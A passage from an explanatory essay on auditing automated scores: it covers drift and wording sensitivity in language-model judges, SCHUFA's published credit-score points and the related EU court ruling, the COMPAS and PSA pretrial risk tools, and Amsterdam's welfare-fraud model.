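A company that trains its own network can leave it unchanged, but one that rents a language model depends on a provider that may replace it within months. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of language models review the same conference submissions with the same instructions. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on 183 random submissions, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 submissions. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five of about 24 papers, so random variation can't explain drops this large.

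Much of the change happened before the final rating. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had both Opus versions rate the critiques alone. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered the accept share by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. A lender that froze its formula would still be exposed to the same kind of change in the answers it uses.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

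| What changes | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| All scores move up or down together | recalibrate |
| Cases change places in the ranking | score every case again |
| Nearly all cases get the same score | do not use the new version |

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score while still writing a specific justification for each. The researchers propose testing any new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of reference cases before anyone relies on it.

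A smaller test can be enough to detect large shifts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 models on 977 Brazilian student essays scored from 0 to 1,000 and found shifts of up to 133 points between versions. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five changes studied, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. If a new version lowered the lender's a by 0.133, equivalent to the 133-point shift, the applicant with a = 0.60 would drop to 0.467. Her log-odds would fall from 0.5 to 0.23, and the lender would refuse her even though her finances had not changed.

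One of the 12 models became unavailable during Sunkavalli's study. An auditor can't rerun a decision on a model that the provider has withdrawn, so the lender would need to keep the questions, the answers and the exact version name. Even the version name may not identify exactly which model was used. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one case in which the same dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results a month apart, and attributes the difference to an unannounced update.

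### Changes of wording

An auditor can test whether answers depend on phrasing by rewording a question without changing its meaning and counting how many answers change. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) did this with definitions of six concepts, including protest and terrorism, in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. Across three models, rewording changed 1.4% to 22.2% of the labels.

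They also replaced each definition with a competing one from the research literature, which changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels. Replacing the definition changed more labels than rewording it for every concept and model, which suggests that the models were using the definitions. For instance, all three models counted a picket by striking nurses as a protest under a 2021 definition, but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes strikes. The highest figures for both rewording and replacement come from Claude Sonnet 5 labelling fake news, where it tended to give every claim in a batch the same label. Without that case, the maximums are 15.2% for rewording and 53.7% for replacement.

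Smaller edits can matter too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of one prompt changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this sensitivity mainly in tasks that require interpretation, which is another reason to avoid asking whether something "seems reliable".

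Clearer rubric wording does not necessarily make the models' scores more accurate. Han and Kim rewrote the parts of a rubric for news summaries that five models disagreed about most. The models then agreed more with one another, but no more with human experts. One criterion in a preliminary check required that an answer ask no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that one answer failed because it asked such questions, but then recorded the criterion as met, with a score of 1. A final sum would include that 1 but not the explanation that contradicts it.

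### Errors that several columns share

A model that fills in ten columns may base them all on one overall impression, so the columns may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Researchers who study human graders call this a halo effect. It could affect Butler and colleagues' system because their model answers all ten questions in one response, though questions about exact thresholds leave less room for it.

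Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a model's sub-scores for an essay after accounting for the essay's overall quality. Across six cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when a model gave all five sub-scores in one call and 0.16 when it gave each sub-score in a separate call. If these correlations came entirely from errors of equal size, 0.31 would make the typical error in the total about 50% larger than if the errors were independent, and 0.16 would make it about 28% larger. Trained human graders show halo too, and he found no convincing evidence that models are worse.

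Using separate calls is therefore an easy precaution. To test for shared errors, an auditor needs the correct answer to each question for a sample of cases, and can then check whether mistakes in one column tend to occur in the same cases as mistakes in another.

Asking other models helps less than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. The number of independent votes this is worth is

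9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in the most confident mistakes of a classifier called Jev. Language models had made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. A lender that checks one model's answers against another's will miss many of the errors that checking against a payslip would catch.

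### Scores that are not calibrated

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the statements are true, so that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 are true. Language models often give poorly calibrated scores when simply asked for a number. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3 model asked for scores between 0 and 1 mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. If the lender's a could take only those values, an applicant with b = 0.40 would be refused at a = 0.5 and approved at a = 1. If her true a was 0.60, she would probably get 0.5 and be refused a loan she qualified for. The researchers got finer scores by using the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No", although finer scores can still be wrong.

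A model can also be consistently harsh. Sunkavalli's 12 models scored the same essays, and their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a builder who chose a model by that measure would not notice the difference.

Comparing a model's scores with human scores on a set of reference cases makes it possible to correct for the model's average error. With a pass mark of 600, one model that scored too low wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting its average error on 100 reference essays reduced wrongful failures to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

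A regression trained on a language model's own answers partly corrects for the model's harshness, just as the constant of 0.7 made up for a network whose estimates were all 0.10 too low. That correction becomes too generous if the provider releases a more lenient version of the model. A checklist with hand-written points does not correct for harshness.

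## Credit scores: published points and unseen inputs

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a new credit score on 17 March 2026 and published the points that make it up. It collects records on about 68 million people from banks, shops and phone companies, and firms buy its scores to judge whether a customer is likely to pay. A person with a copy of their records can now add up their score by hand.

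The inputs are records from other organisations, not estimates from a learned model. One example is the invented lender's figure for the share of a credit limit used. Records should be easier to check than estimates, so this is a favourable case for a published sum.

### Twelve criteria and one total

The new score has twelve criteria, whereas the old method used about 250 data points, according to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. It runs from 100 to 999 points, and more is better. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reproduces the full list of criteria. An invented applicant might score as follows:

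| Criterion | Possible points | Applicant | Her points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | none | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0 to 117 | one | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0 to 99 | two | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0 to 94 | 10½ years | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 5 years | 59 |
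| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0 to 66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | no loan | 61 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0 to 55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | reported | 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 | no credit line | 36 |
| Credit status (how instalment loans ended) | 0 to 19 | no loan | 9 |
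| Total | 100 to 999 | | 798 |

An enquiry is a firm's request to SCHUFA for information about someone. SCHUFA counts several enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing offers from different banks affects the score no more than asking a single bank.

Payment defaults carry the most points. SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no default, 100 to someone who has just settled one, 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years. If the applicant had just settled a default and nothing else changed, her total would be 634 at first, 669 after a year, 686 after two, and 798 again after three, when SCHUFA deletes the entry. While a debt remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells inquiring firms only that she is in default.

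### What people can check with the points

People can now work out in advance how a financial decision will affect their score. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, before the change SCHUFA could only say that the effect depended on the individual case, because a new credit card alone involved six interacting factors. For example, someone with an old bank account and no recent bank enquiries loses 59 points when she gets her first credit card. She loses the 24 points SCHUFA gives for having no card, since a card less than six months old gets none, and the new contract cuts her points for bank enquiries from 117 to 82. A year later, she gets 23 points for the card and the enquiry no longer counts, so this part of her score is one point below where it began, and it rises from then on.

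The public can also check some of SCHUFA's own claims. SCHUFA says enquiries have a weight of around 20%, compared with 40% in the old score for banks. The two enquiry criteria carry at most 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6%, so the first figure is about right. The public can't check the 40% figure this way because SCHUFA did not publish the old weights.

The points also help outsiders judge complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) contains many of them. In it, vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analyses cases that advice centres described between March and May 2026. The centres wrote up particularly striking cases, and vzbv warns that these cannot show how common any problem is, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

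One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts scored 695. The list of criteria shows how this can happen, because it includes neither income nor savings. Someone else complained that living on credit for longer leads to a better score, which is partly true. A person who has never borrowed or held a credit card can reach at most 877 points, because she misses the 57 points for an old card, the 55 for a property loan and the 10 for a repaid instalment loan. But three new instalment loans, one with more than six years to run, lower the score by 136 points compared with having none.

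Another person asked what his home had to do with his finances. SCHUFA explains that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That is only an association, but someone who moves after 20 years at one address loses 94 points, not many fewer than the 112 lost for a default settled two years ago.

A 22-year-old objected that the score treats the normal circumstances of young people as risks. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but several criteria reward long histories. Someone who signed a first bank contract at 18 gets 23 of a possible 69 points for it at 22. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in its "good" or "excellent" class and that scores can improve quickly. A consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* considers the complaint only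 partly justified. To settle the dispute, an auditor would need to know whether young people default as often as older people with the same score.

The published points have at least one gap. SCHUFA states that an enquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but its description of the payment criterion gives no point value for such an enquiry. Someone with one on file therefore can't recalculate their score from that description.

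Publishing the points also encourages people to act in ways that earn more of them. SCHUFA itself advises keeping contracts for a long time and taking out one large loan instead of several small ones. If enough people follow this advice without becoming more able to pay, the points may predict less well, which would show up only in later default figures.

### How SCHUFA chose the points

Before the launch, SCHUFA told heise online that it would keep using logistic regression and avoid complex AI models, which are harder to explain. It removed interactions between factors as far as possible and looked for factors that affect risk in only one direction. Some patterns in the data were awkward to explain, such as that having up to five bank contracts carried no great risk but a sixth worsened the score. SCHUFA also dropped the number of credit cards as a factor.

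Simplifying the score presumably made it less accurate than it could have been. Andre Muhle, who heads the department responsible, said that accounting for recent market changes would by itself have improved the score significantly. The simplification cancelled out that gain, so he expected the new score to distinguish good risks from bad about as well as the old one did.

Muhle also promised an outside scientific assessment. It could cover which borrowers SCHUFA used to fit the points, what it counted as a default and over what period, none of which can be learned from the points themselves. A reader who doesn't know how SCHUFA defines a default can add up the score but can't tell exactly what it predicts.

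SCHUFA's old scores were percentages that expressed a probability of payment. SCHUFA replaced them with points for clarity, but the points no longer show that probability directly. If they are rescaled log-odds, as in an ordinary scorecard, anyone who knew the offset and factor could convert them back to a probability. The list of criteria gives neither, so applicants cannot work out from it what share of people with 798 points fail to pay.

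The evidence on accuracy is SCHUFA's statement, reported by Huertas, that tests by its corporate customers confirmed the score's high predictive accuracy. Those customers lose money if the score is poor, so their judgment is some evidence, but an auditor would need to see the test results.

SCHUFA has also reported that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class under the new method, 9% move up and 8% move down, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those shares apply to everyone on file, about 5.4 million people dropped a class, many presumably without changing how they pay their bills. The figures show that the new score mostly agrees with the old one, but not that either is accurate, since both could be wrong about the same people.

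### Records that other firms supply

The applicant can use her own records and the list of points to confirm that 798 is the correct total. Whether it is the right score for her depends on the records, and some criteria partly measure what firms happen to have reported to SCHUFA.

SCHUFA, for example, gives 38 points for an identity check once somebody has reported one, and zero before that. German banks must check a customer's identity when she signs a contract, so a bank customer with zero points has probably had her identity checked. Zero points means that SCHUFA has received no report of a check, although the criterion's name suggests that no check took place.

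According to SCHUFA, each company decides for itself whether to make an enquiry about a customer who buys on account. Suppose two people make the same four purchases, spread over a year, and pay on time. If one buys from shops that always enquire and the other from shops that never do, the first gets 0 points for this criterion and the second gets 99.

SCHUFA explains the 55 points for a property loan partly by the especially detailed credit check that a bank makes before it lends. The points therefore reflect the bank's assessment, but nobody can tell from them how the bank reached it.

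The rules for reporting defaults are public. A company may report an unpaid bill if the customer has not disputed it and has received at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier. The company must also have warned her that it would tell SCHUFA. According to Jäger, wrong entries can still arise if SCHUFA confuses two people, a company reports a debt that does not meet these conditions, or a creditor fails to report that a customer has paid. In the last case, the applicant would have no score instead of at least 634, and she would have to ask the creditor to correct the record.

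The clearest example of the problem in vzbv's analysis is a complaint about the age of an address. A man disputed the date SCHUFA held for his address. He said SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he provided a certificate from the residents' register, which he would have to pay for, and that it did not tell him where the date had come from.

The analysis does not give the number of points he lost. If he had lived there for ten and a half years and the record showed less than seven months, he would have lost 63 points. The published points let him identify the wrong number and see how many points he received for it, which he could not have done with the old score. They did not help him find the source of the error, and unless somebody corrects the record there, the same wrong date could reach other bureaus or return to SCHUFA.

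Other people in the analysis said that SCHUFA gave only general answers to specific questions or did not reply. One asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. That may have been true of how the points were added up.

Switching banks to save on fees can also lower a person's score, because data protection rules may limit how long SCHUFA can use a closed contract. Someone whose only bank contract is a ten-year-old account would lose 49 points for the contract's age if the account no longer counted once she closed it. She would lose another 35 points for the new contract if it was her only bank enquiry or contract that year, and 38 or 44 if it was her second or third. SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

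Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often the records are wrong. When members of parliament asked about this, the German government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no information on the extent of wrong entries. It referred them to the data protection authorities of the federal states, which supervise credit bureaus. BaFin, the national financial supervisor, explained in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it does not monitor how the bureaus calculate their scores.

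An auditor could measure some of the errors with little effort. The residents' register records when a person registered at an address, so the auditor could draw a random sample of people and compare those dates with the ones used for their scores. The results would be more informative than a count of complaints, because people whose time at an address is overstated gain points and have no reason to complain.

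### Which score the lender sees

Even a correct total may have played no part in a particular refusal, because the lender may still use one of SCHUFA's old industry scores. SCHUFA reports that about 25% of the companies that used those scores have switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028.

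Until then, a bank that used an old score might refuse the applicant with 798 points, even though she had added up her points correctly, because it would not have used that total. SCHUFA describes the industry scores by types of data, such as earlier defaults and the use of credit, but doesn't publish a points table for them. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score, but this is true only for companies that have switched.

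The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the new score, including a separate score for mortgages, as Hesse (2026) summarises in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes these as invisible scores. Companies can also request additional data about a person's creditworthiness, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). SCHUFA rejects the accusation that it lacks transparency. The new score is far more open than its predecessors, but a mortgage applicant needs to know about the score that the lender uses.

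Lenders may also see two people with the same total differently. If SCHUFA has known someone for more than six months but has no bank contract on file, it calculates a score and warns the company receiving it that SCHUFA has little information about the person. Banks often look at their own evidence of income and spending too, which could justify refusing someone with a high score or accepting someone with a low one. The points can't show how much weight a lender gives to the warning or to its own evidence.

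### When producing a score counts as a decision

The division of labour between bureau and lender caused a legal problem before SCHUFA published anything. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

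The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court answered it in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21.

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

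In the notation f(x) = g(h(x)), SCHUFA computes h and the bank applies g, which may be a single rule such as "refuse if the score is below the cutoff". The bank can explain that rule completely without helping the applicant understand her score. The court feared a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe the applicant "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the bank would owe it but generally would not have it.

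Under the ruling, the GDPR lets a bureau produce a score that largely determines the outcome only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to give their view, challenge the result and get a human to intervene. The court confirmed its approach in 2025 in case C-203/22.

Both main objections to the ruling arise because whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with it. A Verfassungsblog commentary supports the result but points out that the same score could be a decision at one bank but not at another. The other objection is that a bureau has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how a lender will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision.

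The lawyers Lölfing and Boardman question the court's premise in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. In their experience, credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. This is a fair reason for caution about applying the ruling to every score, but a contract is weak evidence of what lenders do. A bank could consult five other factors and still refuse nearly everyone below a certain score. An auditor with access to the bank's records could test for this by comparing refusal rates just above and just below possible cutoffs.

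### Germany's new rule on scoring

The ruling left the legal position of German credit scores uncertain. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section could authorise what SCHUFA did. The Court of Justice of the European Union left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The German parliament passed section 37a on 17 April 2026, and it is now in force. According to the Bundesregierung, it regulates which categories of data a score may use and what companies must tell people about the score. An earlier draft excluded names, bank account information and social network data. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most.

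SCHUFA had already published more than that about its new score. The duty to disclose may therefore matter most for the old industry scores and the separate mortgage score, if the law covers them. In June, vzbv raised the open question of whether it covers external credit scores in general, and also asked how anyone would ensure the quality of the data and the validity of the models. A list of the strongest influences would not answer the second question. For the man with the disputed address, the list could correctly show what influenced his score and still include the wrong date.

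## Court and welfare risk tools: what the score was trained to predict

Outsiders can't test how well SCHUFA's points predict, because they don't know which people later failed to pay. American court records are more open, so researchers can often match risk scores with later arrests and missed hearings. They have done this for tools with secret formulas as well as public ones.

Judges have used both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in deciding whom to release before trial. The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, keeps the COMPAS formula secret. The PSA, developed by the foundation Arnold Ventures, has a public points table.

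### Reconstructing a secret formula

COMPAS computes a raw score and converts it to a scale from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Its guide for practitioners prints this formula for violent crime, apart from the numbering of the weights:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three inputs are subscales, which COMPAS computes from a questionnaire that includes the person's criminal record. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) explain in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the documentation lists the questions behind each subscale but not how the answers combine. So outsiders know the form of the final layer but can't compute a score with it.

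Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicts better than simpler methods. They showed online participants short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

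In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the two-factor formula had probably been fitted and tested on the same data. Dressel and Farid had held back a fifth of the cases for testing each time they fitted it, though these came from the same county as the rest. The company also argued that equal accuracy confirms that COMPAS works. That point is fair but limited, and it is a poor argument for secrecy if two numbers from a court file predict as well.

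Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS has 137 inputs, and equivant replied that the risk score has six. The questionnaire collects 137 answers, but it serves many purposes, and COMPAS has 43 scales according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. At most 26 of the answers feed the violence score, and the formula in the guide combines them into three subscales, which it uses along with the two ages. Rudin warned that typing errors could affect more than half of questionnaires, but that estimate covers all the answers. At the same error rate of 1%, only about 23% of questionnaires would contain a mistake among those 26.

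Rudin and colleagues found a way to test part of the printed formula. Age and age at first arrest are the only terms that lower the score. Someone whose first arrest is the current one should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, as long as their other answers add nothing. If the formula is right, the lowest scores at each age must lie on a straight line.

In the Broward County data, the lowest raw violence scores at each age lay on a curve. Each extra year lowered the score by roughly 0.205 below about age 22, but by only 0.026 above age 48. The test assumes that the data include people with the lowest-risk answers at most ages. The researchers couldn't fully check this because they had none of the 12 answers behind the vocation and education subscale.

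Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners and that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and scoring. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answer that the guide contains an equation and that "agency" does not include the person being scored. They take Northpointe's reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age nonlinearly, although Northpointe said only that such transformations were beyond the guide's scope.

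In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS scored Black defendants higher even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history, but its analysis put age into three broad brackets. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so a steep age effect that the brackets miss can look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the violence score, adding race to a linear model of what remained reduced its typical error only from 0.472 to 0.464.

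"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" concludes that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But its analysis lacked defendants' answers about work and drug use, which may differ by race, and the paper acknowledges that only COMPAS's designers could verify its hypotheses.

Some individual scores looked wrong. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, received a violence score of 1 out of 10. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether somebody had mistyped his record, the formula gave his history little weight, or the score was correct. Anyone with the formula and his questionnaire could have found out in a few minutes.

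### Testing published points

The PSA needs no interview. Staff fill in nine factors from court records, and the tool produces one score for missing a hearing, another for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. The missed-hearing score uses four factors:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
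| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A second table converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. Someone with an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing has 3 points, which gives a score of 4. A defence lawyer can check this against the court file.

Most studies find that the scores predict moderately well. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, list twelve earlier validations in which no score rated below "fair". On their benchmarks, "fair" starts at an AUC of 0.55 and "good" at 0.64, so even a good score may wrongly order more than a third of pairs of defendants with different outcomes.

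*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) studied 10,872 felony cases from two court districts in New Mexico. Among people with the lowest missed-hearing score, 90.0% came to all their hearings, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share without a new arrest or charge fell from 92% at the lowest arrest score to about 60% at the highest. The violence flag was less accurate.

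Because the points are public, researchers can also test each factor separately. In an earlier study of 22,387 felony cases from the county around Albuquerque, Severson and Ferguson (*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*, 2024) found AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69. Age had almost no relationship with new arrests there, although the PSA gives points for being young. The violence flag also performed poorly for Black defendants. A court could act on the age finding by changing the points, which would be hard with a score whose components it could not see.

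Pennington County produced a very different result from the same points table. These are the shares of people who came to all their hearings:

| Missed-hearing score | All | White | Native American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest risk) | 67.1% | 84.2% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 57.3% | 62.4% | 55.2% |
| 6 (highest risk) | 58.6% | 53.3% | 59.7% |

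The score predicted court attendance well for white defendants. For Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the cases, the relationship was roughly reversed, and those with the best score had the worst attendance. Someone who recalculated a score of 1 from the public table would have got the correct score but a false impression of how likely many of the people who received it were to attend court.

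The county's records may have caused part of this. Staff recorded only the first failure in each case, and the computer system did not let them enter both a new arrest and a missed hearing. Suppose half of all defendants would miss a hearing, whatever their score. If police arrest 10 of 100 low scorers and 50 of 100 high scorers before they can miss one, the records will show 45 missed hearings for the low scorers and 25 for the high scorers. The high scorers then seem less likely to miss a hearing, although the real rate is the same. But the same rule applied to white defendants, and their scores did not reverse, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

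The rule also makes it hard to accept Zottola and colleagues' headline finding that about two-thirds of people came to court and were not arrested. Of 4,570 cases, they count 1,700 with a missed hearing and 1,697 with a new arrest. If no case could have both, only 1,173 cases, or 26%, had neither. Two-thirds is roughly the share of cases without a missed hearing, and also roughly the share without a new arrest.

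The researchers started with 20,326 cases and excluded the 8,320 that were still open. A person who misses a hearing and never returns may well have an open case, so the exclusion could remove some of the clearest failures to appear. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues dropped about 80% of cases, largely because of unreliable jail data. Some jails supplied handwritten release logs, and at least 40.5% of cases lacked a log. Race was missing for 64.6% of the remaining cases, so nobody could check whether the Pennington pattern occurred there.

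Zottola and colleagues recommend that Pennington County stop using the missed-hearing score to set release conditions and use it, at most, to guide voluntary help with getting to court. They could not have reached this recommendation from the points table.

### What an arrest record measures

Even perfect records would test the PSA only against arrests and missed hearings, the outcomes it predicts. People often describe these outcomes in broader terms. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from a project that supports courts using the tool, lists community well-being and safety as a goal of pretrial decisions and equates it with fewer rearrests. Zottola and colleagues accurately call the second score "new criminal arrest". Severson and colleagues call it "new criminal activity" and define their "public safety rate" as the share of people without a new arrest or charge.

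A validation study can miss the gap between arrests and crimes if it checks predictions against arrest records. Suppose 1,000 released defendants live in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit a new crime. Police arrest 60 of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 100 in the other. A model that predicts arrests correctly will put the average risk at 6% in the first and 10% in the second. A researcher who compares those predictions with arrest records will find them exactly right, even though 20% of the defendants in each neighbourhood reoffend.

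Skewed inputs make this worse, because they help the model predict the skewed label. If the second neighbourhood's residents also have more past arrests for the same conduct, a model that uses past arrests will get a higher AUC than one that ignores them. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise computer scientists for treating such data as a standard benchmark. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they argue that criminal justice data come from noisy measurements and individual judgements that vary from place to place.

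Replacing arrests with convictions would help a little. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions are the better measure for risk scores, but a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so it has some of the same skew. Court records measure missed hearings more accurately than arrests or convictions measure crime, because a court knows who turned up. But the records don't distinguish someone who fled the state from someone whose car broke down, and a judge might want to detain the first and help the second with transport.

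Jacobs and Wallach treat accurate prediction as only one kind of evidence for construct validity. Another is agreement with a different measure of the same thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) used medical records as that second measure for one of the health-care models that use future cost as a label. Judged by cost, the model treated Black and white patients alike, but the records showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

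Courts have no equivalent of those medical records. Surveys of crime victims can suggest how many offences never lead to an arrest, but they can't identify which released defendants committed them. An auditor of the PSA can therefore confirm the points and measure how well they predict arrests, but not how well they predict crime.

### Amsterdam's model of suspicion

The label used to train Amsterdam's Smart Check was more subjective. Caseworkers had been choosing which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine, and the city wanted a model to make that choice instead. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a mistaken referral burdens the applicant. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications that contained errors.

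Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, it used 15 features and referred every application that scored above 0.56. The features included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins such as postcodes.

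The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the training data came from 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether city staff had considered the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. A sum of 15 readable curves would therefore estimate how likely staff were to judge an application worth investigating. If staff had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could learn that pattern.

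The city tested for this before using the model on anyone. Experts re-examined applications that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The first results, in May 2022, were bad. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. These are Lighthouse's figures for Dutch nationality:

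| Measure | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants: flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| All applicants: wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Applicants not worth investigating: flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flagged applicants: wrongly flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that test, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the measure in the last row, since a larger share of the flags against them were mistakes.

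The rows conflict because the groups had different shares of cases worth investigating, which the figures imply were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. When such shares differ, no imperfect model can make all these measures equal. If staff wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the table counts the model as correct for flagging them.

The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model was biased in the opposite direction, so it had not simply copied the caseworkers' bias.

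### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. One way to remove the difference is to use these weights:

| Label | Western | Non-Western |
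| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth investigating | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Not worth investigating | 0.83 | 1.25 |

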